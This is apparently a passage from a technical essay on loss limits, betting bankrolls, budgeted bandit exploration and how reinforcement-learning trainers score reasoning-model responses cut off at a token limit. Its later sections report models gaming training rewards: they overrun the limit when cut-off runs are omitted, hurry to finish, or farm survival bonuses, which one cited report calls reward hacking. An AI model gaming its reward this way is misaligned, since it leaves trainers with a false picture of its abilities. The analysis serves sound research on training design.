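A floor under the score can reward risk because it acts as a free put option, with someone else covering losses below the floor. This option is worth nothing to a bettor that can't stake more than it has, because it has no excess losses to cover. A fair bet therefore has the same average in the score as in money. At fair odds, no betting strategy has more than a 1/20 chance of growing the bankroll twentyfold, and staking everything once on an event with a 1/20 chance achieves this.

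Removing the subsidy for risk doesn't make a bettor careful, though. A risk-neutral bettor with the 60% coin still stakes everything each round, as in the previous section, but the money it loses is now its own. These learners avoid staking everything for other reasons.

These limits hold only if nobody refills the bankrolls. If the Budgeter gave each trader a fresh budget whenever it ran out, a trader that went broke *m* times could lose *m* × *b*, and the firm's losses would no longer be limited to $2. Each new bankroll would also add ε to what the learner could lose, which would weaken its regret bound.

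Proportional stakes also let the learner keep betting. The coin bettor's stakes shrink as it loses, so it always has something left to exploit a later pattern. Ramdas and colleagues insist on the same precaution in statistics. They warn against "betting the farm", or risking the whole bankroll on one bet, because a bettor with nothing left can't register later evidence, however strong. Even a Kelly trader bets the farm when completely certain of an event, and is permanently out of the market if wrong.

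Each trader in these constructions also follows a fixed rule rather than choosing its risks with the cap in mind. The scheme shifts money or influence towards rules that have done well. The population may include a reckless rule, but that rule loses its influence as it loses its money.

This selection takes time. After ten rounds, the few survivors among the previous section's 1,000 all-in bettors together hold, on average, about four times as much as 1,000 Kelly bettors would. A designer who allocated influence by wealth at that point would give most of it to bettors about to go broke.

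Selection can also give bettors a reason to gamble if they know about it. If the designer will keep only the richest of 1,000 bettors after ten rounds, and the other 999 bet the Kelly stake, a bettor who stakes everything each round has a 0.6% chance of winning, compared with 0.1% for betting like the rest. Anyone who survives ten rounds of staking everything has 1,024 units and is sure to win, because no Kelly bettor can have more than about 6. The bankroll still limits what each bettor can lose, but keeping only the richest makes the reward convex in wealth, which encourages risk-taking.

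### Strategic experts

Several of the guarantees hold no matter what the participants want. The coin bettor's regret bound holds even against a hostile opponent. The Budgeter's limit and Ville's inequality hold for every betting strategy, because they depend only on the size of the stakes and, for Ville's inequality, on fair odds. A bettor who can influence the event is no longer betting at fair odds, so its winnings don't show that it can predict anything.

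Guarantees about the quality of predictions are more fragile, because they usually compare the learner with what the experts *reported*, and experts who care about their influence may not report what they believe. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) gives a simple case in which a forecast's loss is its distance from the outcome. An expert who thinks an event has a 49% chance maximizes their expected weight by reporting zero. If a second expert is sure that the event will happen and reports 100%, the reports are evenly split, although the two beliefs together clearly favor the event. With this loss, no natural learning algorithm can guarantee that its regret per round, measured against the experts' true beliefs, goes to zero. The paper does give a truthful rule that keeps the learner's loss within 2.62 times the best expert's in the long run.

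Squaring the distance solves the problem if experts care about their absolute weight, but Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) point out in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that reputation is usually relative. Suppose one of ten experts thinks an event has a 50% chance, while the other nine report 0%. If the event happens, the nine lose a lot of weight, so each remaining unit of weight is a larger share of the total. The first expert therefore gains more from being accurate when the event happens than when it doesn't. Under the standard rule, which multiplies each weight by 1 minus half the expert's squared error, the first expert maximizes its expected share by reporting about 62%.

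Their remedy is a betting rule with a bankroll. An expert's share of the total weight acts as their money, and they stake a fraction η of it, at most one half, in each round. Their new share is

π × (1 − η × (own loss − average loss)),

where π is their current share and the average loss weights each expert by their share. The experts' winnings and losses cancel out, so the shares always add up to 1. An expert can lose at most half their share in a round, so the limit at zero never cuts off a loss. The payoff is therefore a straight line in the expert's own loss, and with squared error, honest reporting gives the best expected share in the next round. With *K* experts, the learner's regret is at most 2√(*T* ln *K*). On forecasts of 267 American football games, the rule did about as well as the standard one when both received the same reports.

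This rule makes honest reporting optimal only for experts who look one round ahead. Freeman and colleagues found cases in which an expert who looks further ahead could gain by misreporting, though only by a negligible amount. They also designed a rule that keeps such experts honest, but could not prove that its regret per round approaches zero. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) addresses that problem.

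The influence limiter has a similar gap. It penalizes raters for the immediate effect of a rating but not for errors the rating causes later, when the system combines it with other people's ratings. An attacker who knows the system's algorithm can plan for those delayed effects, and Resnick and Sami leave this attack as an open problem.

Kelly markets match Bayes' rule only if traders ignore their own effect on the price. In the example above, Ann owns half the money, so her bets move the price against her. If Bob keeps betting as before, she does best by betting as if she believed 69% instead of 80%. The price is then about 55% instead of 60%, so it reflects less of what she knows.

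### New names

Anyone who can go broke and return under a new name can in effect refill their bankroll, so it matters where the new money comes from. In a Kelly market, traders must bring their own. If Ann split her half evenly among ten accounts, each would bet a tenth of what she bet before, and the price and her total winnings would stay the same.

The influence limiter gives every newcomer a starting reputation of *c*/*n*. Its limit on total damage holds for *n* fake accounts, but an attacker with 10*n* accounts could do ten times as much harm. Resnick and Sami proved that no other design can avoid this problem. A system can't distinguish an informed newcomer from a random guesser until it has seen many of their ratings, so it has to restrict both. A recommender that is safe against unlimited fake accounts would have to ignore genuine raters completely.

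The firm of traders avoids the problem by dividing its money in advance. Its list already includes every efficient trading program, including trivially altered copies, and their weights add to a fixed total. A recommender could imitate this by giving each newcomer half the starting reputation of the one before. This would limit the total damage however many accounts an attacker created. But if the attacker registered 50 accounts on the first day, the next honest rater would start with less than a quadrillionth of the first account's reputation.

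## Exploration on a limited budget

The learners in the previous section could judge an expert's forecasts without acting on them. But many agents can learn about an option only by trying it, which uses money or time they could have spent on an option they already know. Researchers call it exploration when an agent tries a little-known option, and exploitation when it uses the one that looks best so far.

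The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. In each round the agent pulls one of several arms and sees only that arm's result. In a simple case, a safe arm always earns 10 cents and a new arm either wins or loses $1. The new arm is equally likely to be good or bad, and the agent doesn't know which. A good arm wins 60% of the time and earns an average of 20 cents a round, while a bad one wins 40% of the time and loses an average of 20 cents.

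With one round to play, the new arm averages zero, so the safe arm is better. The safe arm is also better over two rounds, because a win on the new arm raises the chance that it is good only to 60%, and its average to 4 cents, still less than the safe arm pays. Over 1,000 rounds, however, an agent that pulls the new arm until it is $8 down, then switches permanently to the safe arm, makes about $142 on average, compared with $100 from the safe arm alone.

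*Why wait?* (2026) treats exploration as an investment in which the agent gives up some reward now for information that may increase its reward in every later round. An agent that cares only about the next reward compares immediate rewards, while a very patient agent always explores.

A loss cap can both encourage and discourage exploration. It limits how much the agent can lose on a failed trial, which makes a new arm more attractive. But if trials count towards the cap, each one brings the end of the run closer, which gives the agent a reason to run fewer trials.

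### When failure costs the agent little

Suppose the agent's score for a round can't fall below −70 cents. The new arm's average score is then 15 cents, so the agent tries it even with one round left. If the arm is bad, its average score is −2 cents, and the agent can still learn to drop it. With a floor of −40 cents, even a bad arm averages 16 cents, so the agent never goes back to the safe arm, however much it learns, and the principal loses 20 cents a round. A floor can therefore encourage exploration, but if it is set too high, the agent has no reason to act on what it learns.

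Employers face a similar problem when they want staff to try new methods. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who, in each of two periods, can use a conventional method, try a new one or shirk. For example, the conventional method might succeed half the time, while the new one is equally likely to be a method that succeeds 80% of the time or one that never does. A worker who tries the new method first, and goes back to the conventional one if it fails, averages 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.02 successes over the two periods, compared with 1 from using the conventional method throughout.

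If the employer pays for each success but dismisses anyone who fails in the first period, the averages become 0.72 for exploring and 0.75 for the conventional method, so the worker now has a reason not to explore. Manso finds that, in general, the threat of dismissal can either encourage or discourage exploration, because it also discourages shirking.

In Manso's model, the best contract for encouraging exploration pays nothing for an early success, because the conventional method is more likely to produce one, and rewards later success. It may even pay for an early failure, if that is better evidence of exploration than two successes in a row. In the example, exploring makes an early failure 1.2 times as likely and two successes 1.28 times as likely, so the employer should reward the two successes. The worker also has to be able to rely on the later payment. A series of one-period contracts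 makes exploration more expensive, and sometimes impossible, to encourage.

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested these ideas in a laboratory with 379 people. Each person ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, recipe, colour and price. A letter from the previous manager described a decent strategy for the business district, but the most profitable strategy was to sell a very different product at the school. The main comparison was between five contracts, with 46 to 78 people on each.

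| Pay | Choices of a new location in periods 1–10 | People at the best location at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from periods 11–20 only | 82% | 80% |
| The same, but dismissal after period 10 if profits are below 800 francs | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with 250 francs for anyone dismissed | 59% | 65% |

The people on a fixed wage couldn't lose anything by exploring, but they found the best location less often than those paid for late profits. They were also less likely to keep thorough records (55% compared with 82%). Limiting the loss from failure was not enough to make people explore well without a reward for finding something better.

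The last two figures in the right-hand column leave out people who were dismissed. When Ederer and Manso included them, using their locations at the end of period 10, the threat still reduced success, but the benefit of the 250-franc payment was no longer statistically significant. The result also depends on the threshold. People could earn the required 800 francs at the known location, so staying there was a safe way to keep the job. A threshold higher than they could earn there would have given them a reason to explore.

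An experiment in *Motivating Innovation* (Rosokha and Younge, 2017) seems to point the other way. Each of 300 online workers had 500 moves in a maze and earned 6 cents for every reward they found. Some started with $1.50 and moved for free. Others started with $6.50 and paid 1 cent a move, so the same moves led to the same final pay. One door blocked a possible shortcut and never opened. When most of the rewards lay beyond it, players who paid for moves tried the door 10.82 times on average, compared with 7.27 times for those who moved for free. Rosokha and Younge suggest that innovators should feel the urgency of continuing losses even if their organisation shields them from the consequences.

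The two experiments can be reconciled because the known location in the lemonade game made money, whereas the known route in the maze lost an average of 6 cents a trip once players paid for moves. The shortcut would have let the maze players break even. Their situation was closer to that of the agent in Chen's decline example, which gambled because its steady option was also losing. The maze also measured persistence rather than discovery, since all of those extra attempts failed.

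Sometimes an agent can explore only if its actual losses are limited. Many bandit algorithms start by pulling every arm once. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) shows that if losses have no limit and grow with how unfamiliar a situation is, a single such pull can have an infinite expected loss. If every situation is very unfamiliar, the best policy is never to act. An exposure cap can solve this problem because, unlike a floor on the score, it limits the loss itself.

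### When each trial uses up the run

Suppose an agent has $100 and a reliable tool that costs $1 a job and earns $2. If it spends $5 testing another tool, it gives up the $10 that five more jobs would have earned. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) studies the general problem. Each time the agent chooses an option, called an arm, it receives a reward and uses up some of one or more resources, such as money, stock or time. The run stops when any resource runs out. The agent doesn't know in advance how much each arm earns or uses.

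Such an agent may need to find a mixture of arms instead of a single best one. If two tools earn $1 a call and each has its own allowance of 100 calls, an agent that searches for the best tool and sticks to it earns $100, while one that alternates between them earns $200.

The paper measures regret against an agent that knows all the odds and plays as well as possible. If that agent would earn OPT on average, there are *m* arms, and *B* is the smallest budget, the regret of the best algorithms is about

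√(*m* × OPT) + OPT × √(*m*/*B*),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The first term is the usual price of learning, and the second is the extra price of a limited budget. The budget is counted in units of the most that one pull can use. With ten arms and a budget of 1,000 units, the second term is a tenth of OPT. With 100,000 units it is a hundredth. Quadrupling the budget therefore halves the share lost. Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case, so a small budget makes learning expensive even for a very good learner.

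In that model the agent's budget can only shrink. Perotto, Bourgais and colleagues (2019) posed a harder version, the survival bandit, in *Open Problem*. As in the coin game, rewards can raise or lower the budget and the run ends when the budget reaches zero, but the agent doesn't know the odds.

Riou and colleagues proved that no policy for this problem is close to best for all possible odds. For any policy, there are some odds at which another policy earns more, by an amount proportional to the length of the run. An early mistake can end the run in a survival bandit, whereas in an ordinary bandit it wastes only a few rounds.

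This effect is easy to calculate when each pull wins or loses $1. If an arm wins with probability *p* and loses with probability *q*, the chance that pulling it repeatedly ever uses up a bankroll of *b* dollars is (*q*/*p*)ᵇ when *p* is larger than *q*, and 1 otherwise. Suppose an agent with $1 has one arm that wins 60% of the time and another that wins 40%, but doesn't know which is which. If it always pulls the better arm, its chance of surviving indefinitely is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. If it pulls the worse arm first and the better one ever after, the chance is 0.4 × (1 − 4/9) = 2/9. That first pull reduces its expected long-run earnings by a third, even though every later pull is of the better arm.

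Riou and colleagues first consider policies that divide the bankroll among the arms and drop any arm that has lost its share. All such policies with the same shares have the same chance of ruin, and no other policy has a lower chance across all possible odds. But these policies earn too little because they sometimes permanently drop the best arm after a short losing streak. The paper's improved policy raises every arm's allowance as total wealth passes set levels, so dropped arms can be played again.

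This reverses the usual advice to explore early. An agent with a small budget should begin with whatever seems to work and explore once its budget is large enough to absorb the losses. It can also explore freely near the end, once its budget covers the worst possible loss in every remaining round. An agent that doesn't know when the run ends can't tell when it has reached that point, so it has to stay careful.

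### A limit that locks in the worse arm

A tight limit can stop an agent from learning. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the new arm is good, so the agent should pull it in every round. A designer allows the agent to lose $2 on it overall, after which the agent must use the safe arm for the rest of the run. By the same formula, the chance of reaching that limit is (0.4/0.6)² = 4/9, or 44%. The agent then earns 10 cents a round instead of 20 and can never discover its mistake, because the safe arm's results give no information about the new one.

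A looser limit makes this less likely but raises the cost of testing a bad arm. On a bad arm, the agent takes an average of five rounds to lose each dollar, and it could have earned 50 cents from the safe arm in that time. Each extra dollar of allowance therefore costs $1.50 if the arm is bad. These are the average costs over 1,000 rounds, compared with playing the right arm from the start:

| Limit on losses from the new arm | Chance of dropping a good arm | Cost if the arm is good | Cost if the arm is bad | Average of the two |
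|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 67% | $66 | $1.50 | $34 |
| $2 | 44% | $44 | $3 | $24 |
| $5 | 13% | $13 | $7.50 | $10 |
| $8 | 4% | $4 | $12 | $8 |
| $12 | 0.8% | $0.70 | $18 | $9 |

Most of the cost of the $2 limit is money the agent never earns. The limit looks prudent because it keeps recorded losses small, but those records don't include missed earnings.

### Paying for trials out of a surplus

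*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) sets the limit relative to a safe baseline. In its example, a company wants to test new website designs but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time. If the current design earns 50 cents a round, the company must average at least 45 cents, so each round with that design adds 5 cents to a surplus that can pay for trials. A new design that earns nothing uses up 45 cents of the surplus, so the company can afford one complete failure after every nine rounds with the current design.

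Their algorithm chooses which design to test as a standard bandit algorithm would, then makes a pessimistic estimate of the surplus that would remain after the test. If the estimate is negative, it uses the current design instead. Once a design has been shown to perform well enough, using it no longer reduces the surplus, so the restriction loosens as the algorithm learns. This resembles the investor in the section on Kelly betting who staked only the cushion above a floor. The guarantee is weaker, though, because it concerns expected revenue and holds only with high probability, so bad luck could still push actual revenue below 90%.

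An obvious alternative is to use the current design until the surplus can cover the largest loss that learning could cause, and then start testing. This delay multiplies the regret bound by a factor that grows as the permitted shortfall shrinks. The algorithm by Wu and colleagues instead adds a penalty inversely proportional to the permitted shortfall. Tightening the limit from 10% to 1% makes the penalty about ten times as large, but the penalty grows only slowly with the length of the run, so it matters less over time. Wu and colleagues also prove that some such penalty is unavoidable.

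The surplus grows with the length of the run under a percentage limit, but not under a fixed total. If the company allowed a total shortfall of $5, it could afford ten complete failures at 50 cents each, whether the run lasted 100 rounds or a million.

### Agents that pay for information

Designers of language-model systems now face these problems. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026) considers a developer who has a fixed budget and must choose a language model for each task as it arrives. Each call costs money and shows how well that model performs. The developer doesn't know the price of a call beforehand, because it depends on the length of the answer. After a failure, the system can try again or leave the task for a person. The developer wants to complete as many tasks as possible before the money runs out.

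*Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) applies a similar idea to systems that search for better computer programs. Its method gives an improvement more credit if finding it used less of the budget, and adjusts that credit to the budget remaining. A search that counted only the size of an improvement could keep choosing methods that use more of the budget than equally effective alternatives.

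*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) studies when a language-model agent should stop gathering information and commit to an answer. In one of its tasks, the agent looks for a prize hidden in one of several boxes, and each check reduces the value of the prize by a fixed factor. With two boxes and a 60% chance that the prize is in the first, choosing the first box without checking wins 60% of the time. One check reveals the right box, so it is worth making if the prize keeps more than 60% of its value. If the agent were 90% sure, the prize would have to keep more than 90%. An overconfident agent will therefore explore too little, even if it knows exactly how much each check reduces the prize.

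The agent also needs to know how much of its budget a task will use. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, asked five leading agents to estimate at each step how much more they would need, and to give a warning if they were unlikely to finish. Skill at the tasks was only weakly related to skill at these estimates, with a correlation of about 0.35, though training could improve the estimates. Stronger agents won't necessarily be better at rationing their trials. (A cap on training updates can also affect how much an agent explores, by changing how varied its actions remain, which a later section covers.)

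### Cap size, horizon and refills

A cap on the score encourages exploration because the agent doesn't bear the full loss when a trial fails, but a cap on the run discourages it if trials use up a large share of the allowance. Whether the allowance is large enough depends on how many trials the agent needs to tell the arms apart. In the example, $2 was too little and $8 was about right, although no single pull could lose more than $1.

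The right limit also depends on the number of rounds. In the example, the best fixed limit is $2 or $3 with 100 rounds, $8 with 1,000 and $14 with 10,000. Testing a bad arm costs the same in a longer run, but a good arm has more rounds to earn that money back. If a designer sets the limit for a short pilot and then keeps it for a year, the agent will give up on new options too soon.

Refills can undo the lock-in if the agent keeps its records. Suppose the agent gets a $2 allowance each month and gives up on the new arm only after losing four allowances. The chance of abandoning a good arm is then (4/9)⁴, or about 4%, the same as with a single $8 limit. The agent loses some time waiting for refills, but it can't lose more than $2 in any month. If unspent money expires at the end of the month, whatever is left by then is also worth spending on trials, since the agent has no better use for it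 and can apply what it learns the next month.

Refills are much less useful if the agent keeps no records. An agent that starts each month knowing nothing has a 44% chance each month of dropping a good arm, and it spends an average of $3 a month rediscovering that a bad arm is bad. Over twelve months that comes to $36, three times what it would have cost to settle the question once with an $8 limit.

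## Cut-off runs in training: how to score an agent stopped at its limit

An agent that runs out of budget mid-task leaves no result to judge. In everyday use, someone can add to the budget or finish the job by hand, but in training, the trainer has to decide how to score the unfinished run. That decision affects whether the agent learns to finish in time.

Trainers often face this choice when they teach language models to reason. The model writes out its working before giving an answer, a program checks the answer, and the trainer stops any response that reaches a maximum number of tokens. This cap on the run keeps one endless response from delaying the others. A cut-off run is a response that hits the limit before the model has finished. The trainer can count it as a failure, leave it out of the update, or apply a penalty that grows as a response nears the limit.

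### Agents that hurry the end or put it off

The problem is older than language models. Training programs usually add up an agent's rewards until the episode (one run of the task) ends, which scores everything afterwards as zero. This is neutral only if the agent would have earned nothing by continuing. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and earns 10 for reaching a goal 15 steps away. Walking there scores −5. If the robot can end the episode in one step by falling off a ledge, it scores −1, so it learns to fall. If each step earned 1 point instead, walking to the goal would score 25, but wandering for 100 steps would score 100.

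*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) found both habits in imitation learning, where an agent earns rewards for behavior that a second network can't distinguish from an expert's. One common form of this reward is never negative. In the paper's simplest example, the expert reaches the goal in two steps. An agent that turns back once and repeats the first step earns almost nothing for turning back but collects the first reward twice, so it scores about 37% more than the expert.

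This survival bonus can make an agent look as if it has learned from the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained network that gave every action the same positive reward. The agent had no expert data but still reached about a third of the expert's score, because it earned reward for staying upright. Another form of the reward tends to be negative early in training, when the second network can easily distinguish the agent from the expert, and agents trained on it often learned to end the episode early. The researchers' remedy was to learn a reward for the state after the episode ends instead of assuming that it is zero.

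*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes endings that are part of the task from endings the trainer imposes for convenience. A walking robot's episode might end because the robot fell over, or because the trainer resets it every 200 steps to give it more varied experience.

If the time limit is part of the task, the agent should be able to see how much time is left. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump, which earns 1 point but lands it in a trap where it loses 1 point per step. The best plan is to jump on the very last step, but an agent that can't see the clock does best never to jump. In another example, a driver in a slow queue has to reach an exit nine places ahead. Staying in the queue moves the car forward half the time, while overtaking works 80% of the time but has a 10% chance of a crash.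 Agents that could see the clock learned to adjust their overtaking to the time and distance left. Hopper agents that could see the clock learned to dive forward at the end to gain distance, much as the agent in the coin game gambled in its last round.

If the limit exists only for the trainer's convenience, Pardo and colleagues replace the zero for future reward with an estimate of what the agent would have earned by continuing. With a zero, a robot still balanced at the cut-off would be scored as if it had fallen. Using the estimate, an agent trained on Hopper in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

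If the model's users will face the same token limit as in training, failing to answer before the limit is a real failure. If the trainer set the limit to save computing time, and the model will later have four times as many tokens, being cut off is much weaker evidence that the model was doing badly.

### What a cut-off run scores in its group

Many trainers of reasoning models use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. GRPO samples several responses to the same question and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO has no network that predicts future rewards, so it can't estimate how a cut-off run would have ended.

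A short derivation gives the incentive under each rule. Suppose eight responses finish, four of them right, with a reward of 1, and four wrong, with a reward of 0. The average is 0.5, so a right answer has an advantage of 0.5 and a wrong one −0.5. (Dividing by the standard deviation doubles both numbers but doesn't affect the comparison.) If the trainer omits cut-off runs, each of them counts as 0. When a response has a chance *p* of being right, finishing it has an average advantage of

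0.5*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.5.

With less than an even chance, the model therefore does better by overrunning. The next table adds eight cut-off runs to the same group.

| Treatment of cut-off runs | Average reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | Cut-off run | Answering is better if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0% |
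| Omit from the average and the update | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| Omit from the update only | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 25% |

Leaving cut-off runs out of training resembles the score floor described in the section on limited liability, because a model that is likely to score badly can run to its limit and get a zero instead.

The derivation assumes that the model can make a response longer, that a single run barely changes the group's average, and that the unfinished working gives some sign of how likely the answer is to be right. When the trainer omits cut-off runs completely, overrunning has an advantage of zero. If every run on a question had the same chance of success, finishing would also have an average advantage of zero, so there would be no incentive to overrun. The model can learn to overrun without planning to, because training makes it less likely to go from muddled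 working to a wrong answer, which leaves more probability for other continuations, including more muddled working.

The effect can also reinforce itself. Suppose half the runs on a question have an 80% chance of success and the other half have a 20% chance. If they all finish, half the answers are right. If the weaker half overruns, 80% of the finished answers are right, but only 40% of all runs succeed. The average reward among finished runs is then 0.8, so even a run with a 70% chance of success does better by overrunning. Omitting cut-off runs completely should therefore lead to more of them, higher accuracy among the runs that finish, and lower accuracy overall.

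### Tests of omission

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the three rules in the table and finds all three effects. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics, under a limit of about 8,000 tokens. In their main training run, the same limit at first cut off about 40% of responses. With complete omission, accuracy among finished responses kept rising, but the share of cut-off runs grew and overall accuracy fell, which the report calls "a form of reward hacking". Omitting cut-off runs only from the update gave results between those of the other two rules, as the derivation predicts.

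Counting cut-off runs as wrong lets a model raise its score by finishing more often, even if its answers get worse, because overall accuracy is the chance of finishing multiplied by the accuracy of finished responses. A model that finishes 60% of the time and is right in 70% of those cases scores 42%. If it hurries and finishes 85% of the time but is right in only 60% of those cases, it scores 51%. In the first 100 steps of Skywork's training, overall accuracy rose mainly because the model finished more often, while accuracy among finished responses fell sharply before starting to recover.

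Learning to finish quickly did the models no lasting harm. When the researchers tested them with 32K tokens, enough for nearly every response to finish, the models trained under the three rules were equally accurate on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Training with the penalty had also cut the average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. The researchers therefore trained the final Skywork models without omitting cut-off responses, and the models' responses grew longer and more accurate again when the limit was raised.

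This experiment fits the derivation but doesn't prove that the incentive caused the result. He and colleagues note that omission also leaves fewer responses to learn from. Omission also removes a pressure towards short responses, so responses could get longer even if the model gained nothing by overrunning.

*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in coding models when varying the share of eligible cut-off runs omitted. The more runs were omitted, the faster responses grew and the closer their length settled to the limit. Omitting 30% made responses grow about as fast as omitting all of them. When all were omitted, performance improved quickly and then declined rapidly.

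*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed evidence. With a limit of 20K tokens, omitting cut-off runs helped little, and responses were longer than without it. With a limit of 8K, it clearly helped, and responses became shorter, which the derivation doesn't predict.

Many of the responses cut off at 20K were repeating themselves and showed no sign of stopping. Such responses made up a smaller share of cut-off runs with omission than without it. This counts against the idea that omission teaches the model to pad hopeless runs with repetition, although the model could still be learning to keep working on unpromising ones. One possible explanation is that punishing unfinished text interferes with the model's ability to recognize when a response is complete.

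### The case for leaving cut-off runs out

If the trainer counts cut-off runs as wrong, a model that needs 9,000 tokens to solve a problem correctly gets the same score under an 8,000-token limit as one that writes nonsense. *DAPO* (2025), a report on an openly released training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that such penalties confuse the model about whether its reasoning was sound. It reports that a model with 32 billion parameters scored 30% on AIME when trained with basic GRPO, and 36% when cut-off runs were also left out of the training loss.

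The penalty also falls much more often on difficult questions. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) finds that counting cut-off runs as wrong is a simple and effective way to shorten a model's reasoning. But more than 75% of responses to AIME questions exceeded its limit of 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH500, an easier set of problems. Penalising every cut-off run under that limit therefore pushes the model to shorten its reasoning mainly on the problems that need the most reasoning.

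Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, tested omission at four successive limits while training a 7-billion-parameter model at Nvidia.

| Training limit | Effect of omitting cut-off runs |
|---|---|
| 8K tokens | A clear benefit; at first, about 30% of responses exceeded the limit |
| 16K tokens | A smaller benefit |
| 24K tokens | Almost no difference |
| 32K tokens | Worse than penalising them |

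At the 32K stage, the model trained with omission scored 70.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 71.4% for the model trained with penalties. That gap could easily be chance, since the paper reports a standard deviation of 0.7 points for a single such score. The penalty-trained model had a larger lead on a recent coding test, 48.0% to 45.1%, and also scored higher on the other two tests.

Pardo and colleagues' distinction explains much of this pattern. The tests allowed 32K tokens, so an 8K limit in training cut off many responses that could have finished in the test. A 32K training limit matched the test, so a response that didn't finish was a real failure. But the explanation is incomplete, because the model trained with penalties stayed slightly ahead when both models had 64K tokens. Shorter reasoning may have been useful in itself.

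Skywork's result at 8K is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's. Both teams trained models of the same size on mathematics and tested them with 32K tokens, but only Nvidia's team found that leaving out cut-off runs improved accuracy. The teams used different starting models and training data, so a rule that works at 8K for one model may not work for another.

Omission can also fail because it removes too much data. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a case in which a large share of good responses regularly hit the limit. Omitting them discarded most of the batch, and the few responses left in each group often had identical rewards, so the model could learn nothing from them. If each answer has an even chance of being right, eight finished responses will all have the same reward less than 1% of the time, but two will match half the time. The loss figures did not show the cause. Raising the limit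 solved the problem because the good responses could then finish.

### Penalties and rewards for length

Both rules treat a response that finishes one token before the limit very differently from one that doesn't finish. *DAPO* makes the change gradual. Responses of up to 16,384 tokens carry no penalty. Over the next 4,096 tokens, the penalty rises steadily from 0 to 1, and generation stops at 20,480. The penalty is subtracted from a reward of 1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong or missing one, giving the following totals by length.

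| Length in tokens | Right answer | Wrong or missing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 | 1 | −1 |
| 18,432 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | 0 | −2 |

Within the penalty zone, each additional 1,000 tokens lowers the score by about 0.24 points, while turning a wrong answer into a right one raises it by 2. Generating another 1,000 tokens is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than about 12 percentage points. A right answer at the limit still scores better than a quick wrong one. A model that cannot solve the problem does best to stop before the penalty begins, whereas if cut-off runs are omitted completely, it does best to continue until the limit.

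The soft penalty raised DAPO's AIME score from 38% to 41%. DAPO already used omission and a looser upper limit on training updates (covered in the next section), so this result doesn't show how much the soft penalty would have achieved alone.

Rewarding length can bring back the survival bonus. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) reproduced a rule from earlier work under which a correct answer earns its usual reward plus the fraction of the length limit it used. Responses quickly grew longer, and by step 54 the limit was cutting off 52.9% of them and accuracy had become much worse.

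This is unsurprising given the scoring formula. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so a right answer after 1,000 tokens scores 1.33, while a response that runs to the limit without answering scores 1. At 1,000 tokens, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 67%, or if it can't use the remaining tokens to improve its answer. A right answer just before the limit scores highest, so a model that aims for one will often reach the limit before answering.

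Xin and colleagues' own length reward rises to a peak of 1 when a response is half the limit, then falls to −1 at the limit. This reward kept the share of cut-off runs low. When they moved the peak to the limit, so that long responses had no penalty, lengths again climbed towards the limit and responses started being cut off.

Their training rewarded only length and proper mathematical formatting, without checking whether answers were correct. One model trained this way still averaged 56.8% on three mathematics tests, compared with 53.0% for a model rewarded for correct answers. The researchers suggest that the model already had the mathematical knowledge and mainly needed to learn how to present a solution. If so, a length reward may be much less useful for a model that doesn't already know how to solve the problems.

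### When each rule works better

Counting cut-off runs as failures makes the most sense when the model will face the same limit in use, or when most of its cut-off responses are repeating themselves without making progress. It also works well if few responses hit the limit to begin with. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of responses were too long at first, but the share fell quickly and stayed low as the model adapted.

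Omitting cut-off runs is more defensible when the training limit is much shorter than the eventual one and the cut-off responses contain sound reasoning. Even then, enough responses have to finish for the model to learn from them. The trainer should track both overall accuracy and the share of runs that are cut off, because accuracy among finished responses can rise while the model solves fewer problems. If that share keeps growing, the trainer can raise the limit, which takes more computing time, or start penalising overruns.

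A trainer can also omit only some of the cut-off runs. Li and colleagues keep a cut-off run in the update if its last 128 tokens repeat the 128 before them, or if it already contains a wrong answer. They omit only a random fraction of the rest. In their experiments, training was more stable and final performance was higher than when they omitted all cut-off runs or none. Omitting runs at random also weakens the incentive to overrun, because a cut-off run may still be penalized.

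A graded penalty suits a trainer who can judge reasonably well how heavily to penalize extra tokens. If the penalty is too heavy, the model will rush difficult problems. If the penalty zone begins far beyond the length of most responses, the model has little reason to save tokens until it has nearly run out.

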